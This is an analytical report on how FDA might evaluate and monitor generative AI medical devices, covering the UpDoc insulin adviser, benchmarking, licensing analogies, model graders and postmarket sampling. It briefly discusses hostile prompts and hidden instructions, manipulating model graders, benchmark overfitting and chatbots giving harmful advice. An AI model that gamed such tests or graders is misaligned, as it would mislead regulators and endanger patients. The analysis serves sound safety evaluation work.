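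This design lets testers check the dosing rules at their boundaries, as they would for the infusion pump alarm. If the target range is 80 to 130 mg/dL, they can try readings of 79, 80, 130 and 131. Other rules limit the effect of errors. One adjustment can change the dose by at most 20% unless the clinician decides otherwise. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, UpDoc locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. It can therefore respond safely to symptoms that nobody listed, as long as the software records them.

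The rules cannot correct a wrong entry. Suppose a patient with a reading of 115 says "one fifteen" and the software records 150. The dosing rule, working as designed, may then raise a dose that should have stayed the same. For a patient on 40 units, the 20% limit caps the increase at 8 units. If the same mistake led to three increases in a row, the dose could reach 69 units, provided the clinician's maximum allowed it.

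A maker can easily test for this kind of mistake, because every recorded reading has one right value and a computer can do the grading. Testing 30,000 spoken readings without an error would rule out an error rate above 1 in 10,000. Symptoms are harder to test. UpDoc's summary, which FDA published with the clearance letter, states that the device does not interpret symptoms and only logs whether they are present. But a patient may say, "I was a bit shaky earlier, but I'm fine now." Someone or something has to decide whether that counts as a symptom of low blood sugar, and if the software logs nothing, it will not lock.

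FDA's public documents give no error rate for the conversation. The company did no clinical testing. It supplied software and cybersecurity tests, along with studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks, and FDA judged these sufficient.

FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan for UpDoc. Every change under the plan must keep the "deterministic insulin dosing logic" and pass all the automated tests. Data that arrives by a new route must match manually entered values exactly. A maker can demand a perfect score on a test like this because each case has one right answer.

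A device that looks narrow on paper can have a wide range of inputs if it works through conversation. For example, the plan lists new languages, such as Spanish and Mandarin, as improvements to the user interface. That description is fair for a keypad, but if a language model conducts the conversation, each new language adds a new set of inputs, including its own slang for feeling shaky. The plan's list of changes does not include replacing the language model.

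### Is UpDoc a generative device?

After FDA published its 2026 discussion paper, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI-enabled device. Yet the law firm McGuireWoods reports that UpDoc's maker describes it as the first medical device software with language models that talk to patients.

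FDA's decision summary never mentions a language model or generative AI. The evidence that the device uses a language model comes from the company's announcement and from a patent, which Innolitics examined in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*. The patent describes a large language model that runs the conversation and fills in missing information such as a glucose reading, while a clinical algorithm calculates the dose. The patent doesn't prove what the cleared version contains, but the split it describes matches the two services in FDA's summary.

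The two statements are compatible if FDA classifies a device by the part that performs its main function. In 2024, FDA defined a generative AI-enabled device as one in which generative methods are "integral to the device's output or functionality". UpDoc's main output is an insulin dose, which fixed rules calculate, and a patient can enter everything by keypad. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database accordingly lists it as a drug dose calculator. The choice of predicate also fits this reading, because FDA found UpDoc substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older calculator with keypad entry, although it had thought in 2024 that a generative device would probably fail such a comparison.

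On this reading, the spokesperson was right about FDA's categories, and MedTech Dive went too far in reporting that no device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way". FDA has not publicly confirmed the reading, and the definition can be interpreted differently. The patient can also receive instructions through the conversation, so a model that garbled a number could change the dose the patient takes.

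If FDA later adopts special tests for generative devices, this classification could let a maker avoid them by keeping the model out of the decision. That incentive would be good where the decision is the dangerous part, but bad if nobody then tested whether the model could distinguish a spoken "fifteen" from "fifty".

### Products that cannot be narrowed this way

As of early December 2026, FDA does not appear to have authorised any device that it calls generative itself. Several companies have received a breakthrough designation, which gives a promising product closer contact with FDA during development and priority in review but does not permit its sale. MedTech Dive names Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, which are both developing features that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, and Modella AI, whose tool analyses pathology images and clinical data. In *Harrison.ai Receives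 FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), Harrison.ai announced another for software that drafts radiology reports.

Report-drafting software takes a narrow range of inputs but produces open-ended text. Its maker can collect a representative set of chest X-rays, as for conventional imaging software, but has to grade paragraphs instead of flags. A fixed list of findings would be easier to grade, but radiologists would then have to write the report themselves, which is the work the product is meant to save. Talking therapy is even harder to narrow, because both the input and the output are conversation. Limbic, which offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, is taking part in TEMPO, an FDA pilot that lets companies collect data from real use without premarket authorisation.

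A company can also narrow a product's stated purpose until FDA does not review it. In 2024, the glucose sensor company Dexcom added a generative feature that turns users' readings into personal wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no premarket submission. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and that many companies are staying with products such as administrative tools until FDA clarifies what evidence it wants.

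## Would examining a device as doctors are examined work?

Medical boards license doctors who have passed written exams and treated patients under supervision, without testing them on every patient they may meet. In its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA asked whether it could assess generative devices in a similar way. A maker would first test the finished device on a broad set of prepared cases, which FDA calls benchmarking, and then on real or acted patient encounters, which FDA calls clinical confirmation. Riskier devices would need more of both.

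### A grid for risk

FDA would rate each generative function on two axes. The first describes what the function does. At the low end it gives information without recommending anything, such as a score for the risk of heart disease. Next come functions that direct someone to act, then functions that act under a clinician's supervision, and finally functions that act alone. The second axis describes how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Four of FDA's examples, which Innolitics lists, show how the axes combine:

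| What the function does | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advises a person | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

A maker could not lower a device's rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. FDA would also consider how a whole conversation might develop, because a chat that begins with general information can end with a recommendation. Arnold & Porter notes that FDA thinks informing and directing may lie on a continuum.

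FDA suggests that functions for patients may carry more risk than functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to presuming this, arguing that a tool that prepares a patient for a future appointment is much safer than one that recommends changing a medicine today. That distinction is sensible, but FDA's concern has some support, because participants in the Oxford trial struggled to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

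Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As a device becomes more autonomous, fewer people can catch its errors, so each error is more likely to cause harm. But autonomy is only one part of the probability of harm, so two chatbots could have the same place on the grid even if one gave dangerous advice 100 times as often or had 100 times as many users.

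The grid also lacks rules for using it. Covington notes that FDA did not say how much testing each region would require. The Chamber wants objective criteria and worked examples, and fears that a small change in how a maker describes a device could greatly change what the maker must do. Makers would then design devices to fall on the less demanding side of a boundary instead of designing them to reduce risk.

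### The ten things a benchmark would probe

FDA proposes ten elements of benchmarking, from which a maker would select according to the device's intended use and risk.

| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | How soon the device tells someone to seek help as a case develops; whether it reassures too easily or sends too many people to hospital |
| Staying within its purpose | Whether hostile prompts, hidden instructions, emotional pressure or a long conversation draw it outside its purpose; whether it refuses too much |
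| Handling uncertainty | False confidence about contested or outdated information; whether it defers to a clinician when it should |
| Clinical knowledge | Use of current guidelines; awareness of drug interactions, contraindications and patients with special needs |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions; a complete list of possible diagnoses; settling on one too early |
| Working with numbers | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function; unit conversions; implausible values |
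| Communication | Clear language, empathy, coercive wording and anything that encourages too much trust |
| Reliability | Whether answers hold up across repeated runs, rewordings, a different order of facts and long conversations |
| Performance in subgroups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Multi-step action | Safe planning, noticing when a tool has failed, and asking a human before doing anything irreversible |

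The list covers many failures that researchers have already measured, from advice that changes with the wording to GPT-4's response to the intern's plea.

Benchmarking would still rely on samples. If a maker ran 300 cases for one element and found no failures, it could rule out only a failure rate above 1%. That may be enough for unclear language but not for missed emergencies, so the maker should not divide its cases equally among the elements.

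FDA would want makers to set their methods and pass marks before testing and to base scoring on clinical guidelines or rules that experts have validated. The graders should be independent of both the device maker and the model developer. Independent organisations might maintain the test cases and run part of the assessment. Innolitics likes the idea of a common exam, which would let reviewers compare devices. A common exam would suit two chatbots with the same purpose better than an insulin adviser and a therapy chatbot.

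### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

A benchmark may miss problems that appear with real users and in clinical routines. FDA therefore describes five ways to confirm benchmark results, in rising order of rigour and exposure to patients. The last column below matters because a correct reply doesn't help if nobody understands or follows it.

| Method | What happens | Do users act on the device's output? |
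|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes inputs from past patients, with synthetic cases where data are scarce | No |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs during normal care, but its outputs stay hidden from the people giving it | No |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients | Only in an acted encounter |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases, sometimes without knowing which answers came from it | Not necessarily |
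| Prospective study | People use the device under a study plan, sometimes in a randomised trial | Yes |

Shadow deployment suits software that drafts X-ray reports. The software is tested on the X-rays the hospital receives, which solves the problem of finding a representative sample. Shadow deployment works less well for a chatbot, because patients cannot respond to a reply they never see, so the test covers little beyond their first message.

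FDA would not require a prospective study for every device, and the Chamber asked for examples of when shadow deployment would be enough.

When there is no single correct answer, FDA suggests comparing the device with clinicians. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two possible standards: the consensus of a qualified panel and "a median clinician in practice". If a doctor will use the device, it may be fairer to compare how doctors perform with and without it.

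Either comparison takes many cases. Suppose doctors give wrong advice 10% of the time, and a maker wants to show that its device is no more than 2 percentage points worse. If the two are in fact equally good, a standard formula gives the number of cases needed:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02² ≈ 3,500

The maker needs that many for the device and the same number for the doctors, or fewer if both answer the same cases. The 1.96 gives a device that is exactly 2 points worse than the doctors at most a 2.5% chance of passing, and the 0.84 gives an equally good device an 80% chance. FDA acknowledged that its proposed designs might be too small for traditional measures of effectiveness and asked how makers should choose sample sizes.

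A median clinician is also an awkward standard because different doctors make different mistakes. If every doctor mishandles 3% of emergencies, a patient whom one doctor wrongly sends home may get better advice from the next, but a device that mishandles 3% may fail the same kind of patient every time, wherever it is used. Most of ChatGPT Health's errors on emergencies, for example, concerned asthma. A maker should therefore report which kinds of cases its device gets wrong as well as how many.

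### The case for licensing a device

FDA cites three articles that extend the comparison with doctors. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, describes the one by Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Like FDA, they start from the problem that nobody can test every interaction before sale, and they point out that society already handles this problem with doctors. They suggest that an AI tool could likewise take certification exams, work under expert clinicians as in a residency, and face regular recertification.

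Patel and Blumenthal would treat clinical AI as "a novel form of intelligence, not a traditional medical device". FDA adopts their method but not that premise, because it says it regulates medical devices and not generative AI as such. Patel works on regulatory strategy for Google, which develops foundation models and has a commercial interest in the rules.

The second article, by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, concerns AI that practises medicine with little or no supervision. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman described how the article's proposal would apply to an AI model giving primary care in a rural clinic. The model would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat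 a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. The licence would cover a defined range of work in that setting and would have to be renewed every year or two.

The supervised period is the most useful part of this plan. Its cases come from the clinic's own patients, which removes much of the guesswork of writing test messages. But even if clinicians review 2,000 cases and find no serious errors, they can rule out only a serious error rate above 0.15%. Bergman also wants each health system to test a licensed model on its own patients. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for detecting a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a warning that a vendor's good results may not hold elsewhere.

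The third article FDA cites, by Oscar Freyer and colleagues in Dresden, supports the analogy less than the citation might suggest. According to TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025), the researchers discuss regulating AI agents like medical professionals as a long-term option, with agents gaining autonomy only after showing that they work safely. They think voluntary alternative pathways and rules that adapt to data from real use are more realistic.

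Licensing also includes penalties. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) asked whether it was time to license clinical AI. According to a Penn LDI summary, their proposal includes suspending licences and keeping a public database of disciplined models. Supervising clinicians and their institutions would be liable for models with restricted licences, while developers would become liable as models gained autonomy. A model has no career to lose, so a penalty can influence its behaviour only through the people and companies responsible for it.

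### What an exam score says about a doctor

A licensing exam samples a small part of medicine, but it can still be informative because human abilities tend to be correlated. A student who can explain heart failure can usually recognise it in a patient, so an examiner can test one ability and infer something about the other. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that exams work because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of patterned ways, and a good question exposes the common ones. A model that misunderstands in other ways can pass without understanding the concept. The models in that study defined concepts almost perfectly but struggled to apply them.

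Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that examiners refined medical exams over decades by observing how people performed, and that researchers compared candidates' scores with their later professional success. No comparable history links a model's exam score to its work with patients. Yet 60 of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models used public benchmarks built from medical exams.

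A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to measure. Researchers can check this partly by seeing whether scores predict an outcome outside the test. Alaa and colleagues suggest matching exam cases with similar patients in hospital records, then comparing a model's accuracy on the two. In experiments with hospital data, they found significant gaps in the validity of popular medical benchmarks.

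Even a correlation across many models could mislead a device maker. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that, unlike people, models have known design features that strongly affect their results on most tasks, and that developers release only models that did well in internal tests. Larger models might score better on both drug knowledge and recognising emergencies, for example, but training one model to know more about drugs would not necessarily make it better at recognising emergencies. In the MeditronFO project, medical training raised exam scores but made four of the six models worse at following instructions.

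### Strong knowledge, uneven safety

Several benchmarks show that a model can do much better in one area than in another. On *MedBench v4* (2025), a Chinese medical benchmark, foundation models did relatively well on knowledge and reasoning but averaged 18.4 out of 100 on safety and ethics, compared with 54.1 overall. Harder questions or stricter scoring may partly explain the difference, but a reviewer who saw only the knowledge scores would have missed it.

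In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), seven models extracted between 92.5% and 95% of the important information from clean cases. On a separate task about clinical priorities, five of them got 39 of 40 questions right. When the researchers added irrelevant details, emotional language, contradictions and events in the wrong order, the models' scores on the study's own index differed by a factor of 7.8. The index is not an error rate, so the worst model did not necessarily make 7.8 times as many mistakes, but the models differed in ways that the clean cases had not shown.

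*First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on 1,100 tasks based on consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Experts had made three judgements about each of 4,249 possible actions. Following a system's recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. A multiple-choice exam is badly suited to finding omissions because it lists the right action among the options.

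The same study also found that the specialised clinical tools did better than the general models. In a randomised comparison of 101 generalist physicians, those with AI assistance did better than those with conventional resources. A device can therefore help a trained user even if nobody should follow its recommendations without checking them.

### From benchmark scores to clinical results

Few studies follow a model from its test scores through to patient outcomes. Of the 11,628 publications that Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined, only 2.5% used a randomised, controlled or prospective design, and 84 were randomised trials. Half of the trials that named a model in the title or abstract did not identify the version precisely enough for readers to know which system produced the result.

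*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) compares three studies in which good early results did not carry over. In one, models that did well on licensing exams performed up to 15% worse on real hospital cases. In another, language models led health workers to reconsider their tests and diagnoses, and the workers preferred the notes written with AI help. But the workers did not get better at giving tests, such as those for malaria, to the patients who needed them. The AI help would still have looked successful on a benchmark based on the workers' opinions.

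The third was the Oxford trial, where the figure dropped from 95% for models alone to 34% for their users. Raman and colleagues divided this drop into steps. The models' figure fell to 83% when they were given a single message in a patient's own words, and to 64% in conversation. These two steps accounted for 31 percentage points of the drop, and the step from the models' replies to the participants' own answers accounted for the other 30.

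FDA's proposed benchmarks could measure the first 31 points if they used patients' messages and full conversations. The benchmarks, retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment could not measure the other 30, and an actor may not choose as a worried patient would. This is a strong argument for a prospective study of a chatbot that advises the public. Raman and colleagues warn that the size of each early step depends on the order of the analysis, and that the losses could be distributed differently for another device.

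A proposed document called a BenchmarkCard is meant to reveal in advance any gaps between a benchmark and the way people will use a device. The benchmark's designer records who wrote the cases, whether they contain all the facts, whether they involve a conversation, and who makes the final decision. The device's maker then compares each answer with how people will use the device. The card does not close any gap, but it could help a reviewer decide which kind of clinical confirmation to require.

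### Leaked questions and scores near the top

A public benchmark's questions can end up in a model's training data unnoticed, and a device maker using another company's model usually can't check. Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025), in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, cite an experiment on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. When researchers made subtle changes to the problems, the performance of 51 models fell by an average of 39.4%. The models may have been fitted too closely to the original problems, although changed problems can also be harder.

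Keeping the questions secret helps, but FDA wants benchmarks that makers can reuse. Each time a maker tests a device built on a rented model, the questions pass through the model developer's computers. The test's owner would need a contract forbidding the developer from keeping the questions or training on them, and would still have to replace the questions regularly.

A maker can also fit a device to a secret test by testing it repeatedly. Suppose 20 versions of a device would each answer 80% of all possible questions correctly. On a test of 500 questions, their scores would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. If the scores varied independently, the best of the 20 would be about 83% on average. A maker that submitted only that score would report an improvement that didn't exist. To prevent this, FDA could limit the number of attempts or require makers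 to report them all.

Another problem is saturation, which occurs when most models score near the top of a benchmark, so it no longer separates good ones from better ones. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reports that standard tests are saturating quickly. One system has reached 95% on PubMedQA, a set of questions drawn from medical research. Requiring models to pass the US licensing exam would not exclude many current ones, since models had matched or exceeded clinicians on such exams by 2026. Bergman's plan would therefore have to rely mainly on the supervised period to find unsafe models.

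A high score is also a poor measure of how often a model still makes mistakes. If a model answers 39 of 40 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 87% to almost 100%. A model at the lower end would make many times more mistakes than one near the top.

### Grading with another model

The third evaluation method Badano described in 2024, after benchmarks and human experts, was to have another model grade the device's replies. A model can grade far more replies than experts can, but Garcia and colleagues warn that any error in its grading becomes an error in the device's result.

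Model graders also have biases. Garcia and colleagues list preferences for longer replies, replies in a particular position, and text the grader itself wrote. Someone can also manipulate a grader with text designed to win a better score. FDA would apply its independence requirement to model graders too, which would rule out a grader from the company that developed the device's model. But models from different companies might still miss the same errors.

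*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) shows why developers want automated grading. Its panel of models scored 2,849 medical answers 99,715 times, or 35 times each. At a minute per score, clinicians would have needed more than 1,600 hours. But the paper also cites an experiment in which different models' scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Each model was consistent with itself, so running the same grader again would not have revealed the disagreement.

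Graders who agree little on scores may still agree on which replies are worse, because one grader may be stricter than another. *No-Harm-Jury* cites other research in which a varied panel of models outperformed a single large grader. In a premarket test, however, the panel's strictness can determine whether the device passes.

Innolitics proposes that clinicians label 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and that the maker use those labels to train a model grader. The saving is large, but 1,000 labels may be too few when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of replies are harmful, and the grader catches 80% of these but also flags 2% of the safe ones. It will flag

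0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 2% ≈ 2.8%

of all replies, and most of those will be safe. The maker can correct for this if it knows the grader's error rates:

harmful share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here the formula gives a harmful share of (2.8 − 2) / (80 − 2), or about 1%. But if the maker estimated the 2% false alarm rate from 1,000 safe replies, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%. The harmful share could then be anywhere from zero to about 2%, even if the maker knows the detection rate exactly.

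The maker can remove the false alarms by having clinicians read every flagged reply. In a test of 30,000 replies, about 830 would be flagged, and reading them at two minutes each would take about 28 hours. Clinicians would also need to read a sample of the replies that the grader passed, to estimate how many harmful ones it missed. This reduces the clinicians' work but leaves the judgement to them. Garcia and colleagues conclude that model grading could complement human evaluation, rather than replace it, where safety is critical.

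### Is competence the right word?

The Chamber objects to claims of generalised "competency". It wants makers to test the specific tasks a device performs, such as collecting information, suggesting treatments or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, without implying that the device has human-like ability. The uneven benchmark results support this objection, since a model that passes a broad exam may lack untested abilities that a doctor who passed it would have.

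FDA's proposal is closer to the Chamber's position than its comparison with doctors suggests. Makers would test the finished device for its intended use, and several of the ten elements match the Chamber's examples. But once a device is on sale, patients may take "passed a competency exam" to mean that it can handle whatever they ask. FDA could make that misunderstanding less likely by requiring makers to list the tasks they tested and the result for each.

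Lenz objects that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. In device law, verification checks that a product meets its specifications, and validation checks that it meets users' needs. Lenz considers the proposed methods reasonable and notes that makers of other devices have used them. New names could cause confusion when a maker fits them into its existing quality records. In FDA's defence, the ten elements give makers of generative devices more detail about what to verify than the general terms do.

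Lenz's second objection is harder to answer. A maker should derive its pass marks from the device's design requirements, but FDA doesn't explain how to write those requirements for a device with such varied outputs. It is harder to set a target for "respond well to a distressed patient" than for "flag bleeding on a CT scan," where sensitivity is a natural measure. Comparing the device with a clinician partly answers this, but a maker still needs to know which clinician to compare it with, on which cases, and how much worse the device is allowed to be.

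A maker could instead work backwards from the harm it considers acceptable. In the earlier example of bleeding in the brain, one message in 10,000 came from someone with the condition, and one in four of those whom the chatbot wrongly reassured came to serious harm. If the maker will accept serious harm in at most one message per million, the chatbot may wrongly reassure no more than 4% of these patients:

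0.000001 / (0.0001 × 0.25) = 0.04

By the rule of three, 75 representative cases without a failure would support that claim. At 20 million messages a year, the target would still allow about 20 people to come to serious harm from this one hazard. A reviewer might reasonably refuse a chatbot that reassured one in 25 people with bleeding in the brain.

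## How far can monitoring after sale fill the gap?

A chatbot with 100,000 uses a month receives 30,000 messages in its first nine days, as many as its maker would have to test before sale to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000. Real users write these messages in their own words, so nobody has to guess what people will ask or how often, and some will be requests that no test writer thought of. In its 2026 discussion paper, FDA asked whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device in return for closer monitoring afterwards, MedTech Dive reported.

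Real use includes inputs that premarket review could not cover, but someone still has to notice when a reply is wrong, and by then a patient may have acted on it.

### Four ways to watch a device

According to Arnold & Porter, the methods FDA describes include periodic repeat benchmarking, clinician review of samples, and checks for drift or declining performance. Existing law also requires makers to report certain injuries and malfunctions.

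| Method | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic retesting | The premarket cases, pass marks and graders | Failures on messages unlike the test cases |
| Clinician review of sampled conversations | Stored conversations, permission to read them, and enough facts to judge the reply | Most rare failures, and harm that happens after the conversation |
| Drift detection | Stored inputs and an earlier set to compare them with | Wrong answers to familiar messages |
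| Adverse event reports | Someone who notices the harm and connects it with the device | Errors that show up only across many patients |

Retesting has the same weakness here as after a supplier's update, because the test cases stay fixed while the way people use the device changes. A maker can add every failure it finds in real use to the test, but should score the original cases separately so that results stay comparable over time. It also has to keep the test's answers up to date, because a device that follows a new treatment guideline will lose marks against answers based on the old one.

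Drift detection can cover every message because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. FDA's advisers recommended comparing local data with the training data, according to the minutes of the second day of FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting* (2024). A maker that rents its model usually doesn't have the training data, so it would have to use its premarket test cases or the first month's messages instead. If 2% of the test messages were in Spanish and 10% of this month's are, the maker learns that it has little evidence for a growing group, but not whether the Spanish replies are any worse.

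Statisticians call a change in the mix of inputs covariate shift. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and correct outputs changes. For example, if a regulator withdraws a drug, the same question about it needs a different answer, and a monitoring program that checks only the questions will not detect the change. A device can also become less useful because medical practice changes. Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego Health told FDA's advisers about a tool for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. At first it influenced clinical decisions in 20% of cases, but testing for the virus improved and the hospital stopped using the tool in 2020.

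Clinician review comes closest to checking what patients read, but the clinician needs something to compare the AI's reply with. In radiology, the AI's draft can be compared with the final report, which a radiologist has edited. Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners told the advisers about a study in which experts reviewed 3,000 reports and found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of the AI-written impressions (the summaries of findings), and in 1% after radiologists had edited them. When errors are this common, a modest sample is enough to estimate their rate, and the 95% interval for the 4.8% figure is about 4.0% to 5.6%.

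Edits are an imperfect measure of the software's performance, though. Peter Elkin, a committee member, warned that a single clinician's correction may be wrong. If radiologists come to trust the software and stop checking it closely, they will make fewer edits and the software will appear to have improved.

A chatbot that people use at home usually produces no final report. A reviewer can judge whether the reply was reasonable given the message, but may never learn that a user's headache came from a brain bleed. Finding out would require contacting the patient or linking the conversation to medical records, probably with the patient's consent. The American Medical Association told FDA's advisers that patients should be able to opt out of data use. This protection is reasonable, but if people who write about suicide opt out more often than others, reviewers will see fewer of the most dangerous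 conversations.

Reviewers can also miss harm by reading too little of each user's history. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who seem to drift over days or weeks towards delusions or suicidal crises. A user can deteriorate through lost sleep, compulsive use or withdrawal from other people without the chatbot writing anything overtly unsafe. The maker of a therapy device should therefore sample users and read all their conversations, which takes far longer than reading one message from each.

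### How many people get a harmful answer first?

Suppose a device is used 100,000 times a month and gives a harmful answer in 1 of every 10,000 uses, or about ten a month. If clinicians read a random 1% of the conversations, they will see a harmful answer once every ten months on average, and the device will give about 100 in that time. There is a 37% chance that they will see none in the first ten months. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would have to read for 30 months, during which the device would give about 300 harmful answers.

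The average number of harmful answers up to and including the first one that reviewers find is

1 / share of harmful answers that reviewers find

Reviewers who read a random 1% of answers find about 1% of the harmful ones, so the device will have given an average of 100 harmful answers by the time they find the first. That average doesn't depend on how many people use the device or how often it fails. If the device failed ten times as often, reviewers would find the first harmful answer in one month instead of ten, but about 100 people would still have received one.

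To reduce that number, the maker has to raise the share of harmful answers that reviewers find. Reading 10% of conversations would cut it to ten, but at two minutes each this would take clinicians 333 hours a month. Targeted sampling takes less time. Suppose conversations that mention danger signs such as chest pain, overdose or self-harm make up 2% of use and contain half of the harmful answers. If clinicians draw their 1,000 reviews from these 2,000 conversations, they will find a quarter of all harmful answers.

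The other half of the harmful answers are in conversations that nobody reads. The maker could go back to choosing 200 of the 1,000 reviewed conversations at random, which would raise the average only from four to five. Those 200 would reveal common faults in ordinary conversations but hardly ever a rare one.

A maker could also have a second model screen every conversation. If it catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, clinicians will have to read about 1,008 flagged conversations each month, eight of them harmful. Reading these takes about as long as reading a random 1% of all conversations but finds 80 times as many harmful answers.

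Finally, the maker could limit the device's use at first. FDA's advisers discussed an interim phase before large-scale release. If the device has only 5,000 uses a month, clinicians can read every conversation in about 167 hours a month.

| Approach | Conversations read each month | Average wait for the first finding | Harmful answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 1,000 | 10 months | 100 |
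| Random 10% | 10,000 | 1 month | 10 |
| Targeted at danger signs | 1,000 | 12 days | 4 |
| Automated screening, then clinicians | About 1,008 | 4 days | 1 or 2 |
| Limited release, everything read | 5,000 | 2 months | 1 |

All these figures assume that clinicians read the conversations promptly and recognise every harmful answer. If they miss one in five, 100 becomes 125.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the harm that FDA's proposed trade could allow. Suppose FDA let a maker sell its device after 3,000 test cases without a failure instead of 30,000. By the rule of three, the failure rate could then be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, random review of 1% of answers would take a month on average to find a harmful one, and the device would have given 100 by then. One finding would not show whether the rate was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, so the maker might need several before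 it withdrew the device. That delay may be acceptable when the failure is unclear wording, but it is much harder to accept when the failure is a missed emergency, because some of the 100 patients could die.

### Can a screening model be trusted?

The 80% detection rate in this example is invented, and there is little evidence on real rates. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) compared a model's verdicts on clinical answers with clinicians' verdicts. The model flagged seven of the eight answers that clinicians had judged unsafe, so the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 47% to nearly 100%. A second model wrongly flagged about 2% of safe answers. At that rate, clinicians in the example would have to read about 2,000 flagged conversations each month.

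Dale Webster of Google told FDA's advisers in 2024 that generative outputs require human judgement to assess, which makes large-scale monitoring slow and costly. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of models used as graders, calls automated evaluation essential because healthcare AI systems need continuous monitoring. Both positions can hold if a model only selects conversations for review and clinicians judge them.

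Small studies of mental health chatbots suggest that such monitoring is practical, but they do not show how much it misses. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an automated alert. A clinician reviewed every alert, and none was serious enough to require a phone call. But the pilot excluded higher-risk users, such as people with suicidal thoughts. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, two researchers read transcripts twice a week, but the study did not measure how many dangerous messages the safety system missed.

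A maker can estimate its detection rate by mixing known harmful conversations in with the real ones. If the screening model and the clinicians together catch 80 of 100 added conversations, the rate is probably between 72% and 88%. This method works only for kinds of harm that the maker can write examples of.

### What injury reports leave out

US rules require makers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if they happened again. Importers and facilities such as hospitals have reporting duties too. The reports go into an FDA database called MAUDE.

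Someone must notice a harm before it can be reported. Suppose one in four harmful answers leads to a serious injury, and one in ten of those injuries is reported. Reports would then reveal 2.5% of harmful answers, more than a random 1% review would. But by the formula above, the device would have given 40 harmful answers and seriously injured ten people by the time of the first report.

Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023, and 594 of them concerned two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter. These counts don't show that the two products are the most dangerous, because the database doesn't record how often people use each device, and a careful maker may report more than a careless one. About 91% of the reports described malfunctions. Two described deaths, but neither account linked the death to the device.

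All 943 reports also omitted the location of the event, and 32% omitted the date, compared with 22% of reports for medical devices generally. To investigate a chatbot's failure, investigators would need the conversation and the model version as well.

Some errors cannot appear in an individual report. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance may be healthy, but the device overestimates the risk for the group. Similarly, if a chatbot more often fails to recommend needed clinic visits to women than to men, no woman could discover this from her own conversation. Babic and colleagues suggest that makers report every quarter on changes in training data and conditions of use, and check whether similar patients get similar results.

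For most devices, FDA has no adverse event reports to examine. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events for 36 devices, or 5.2% of the devices it studied. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the other devices are safe.

### What recalls show about evidence before sale

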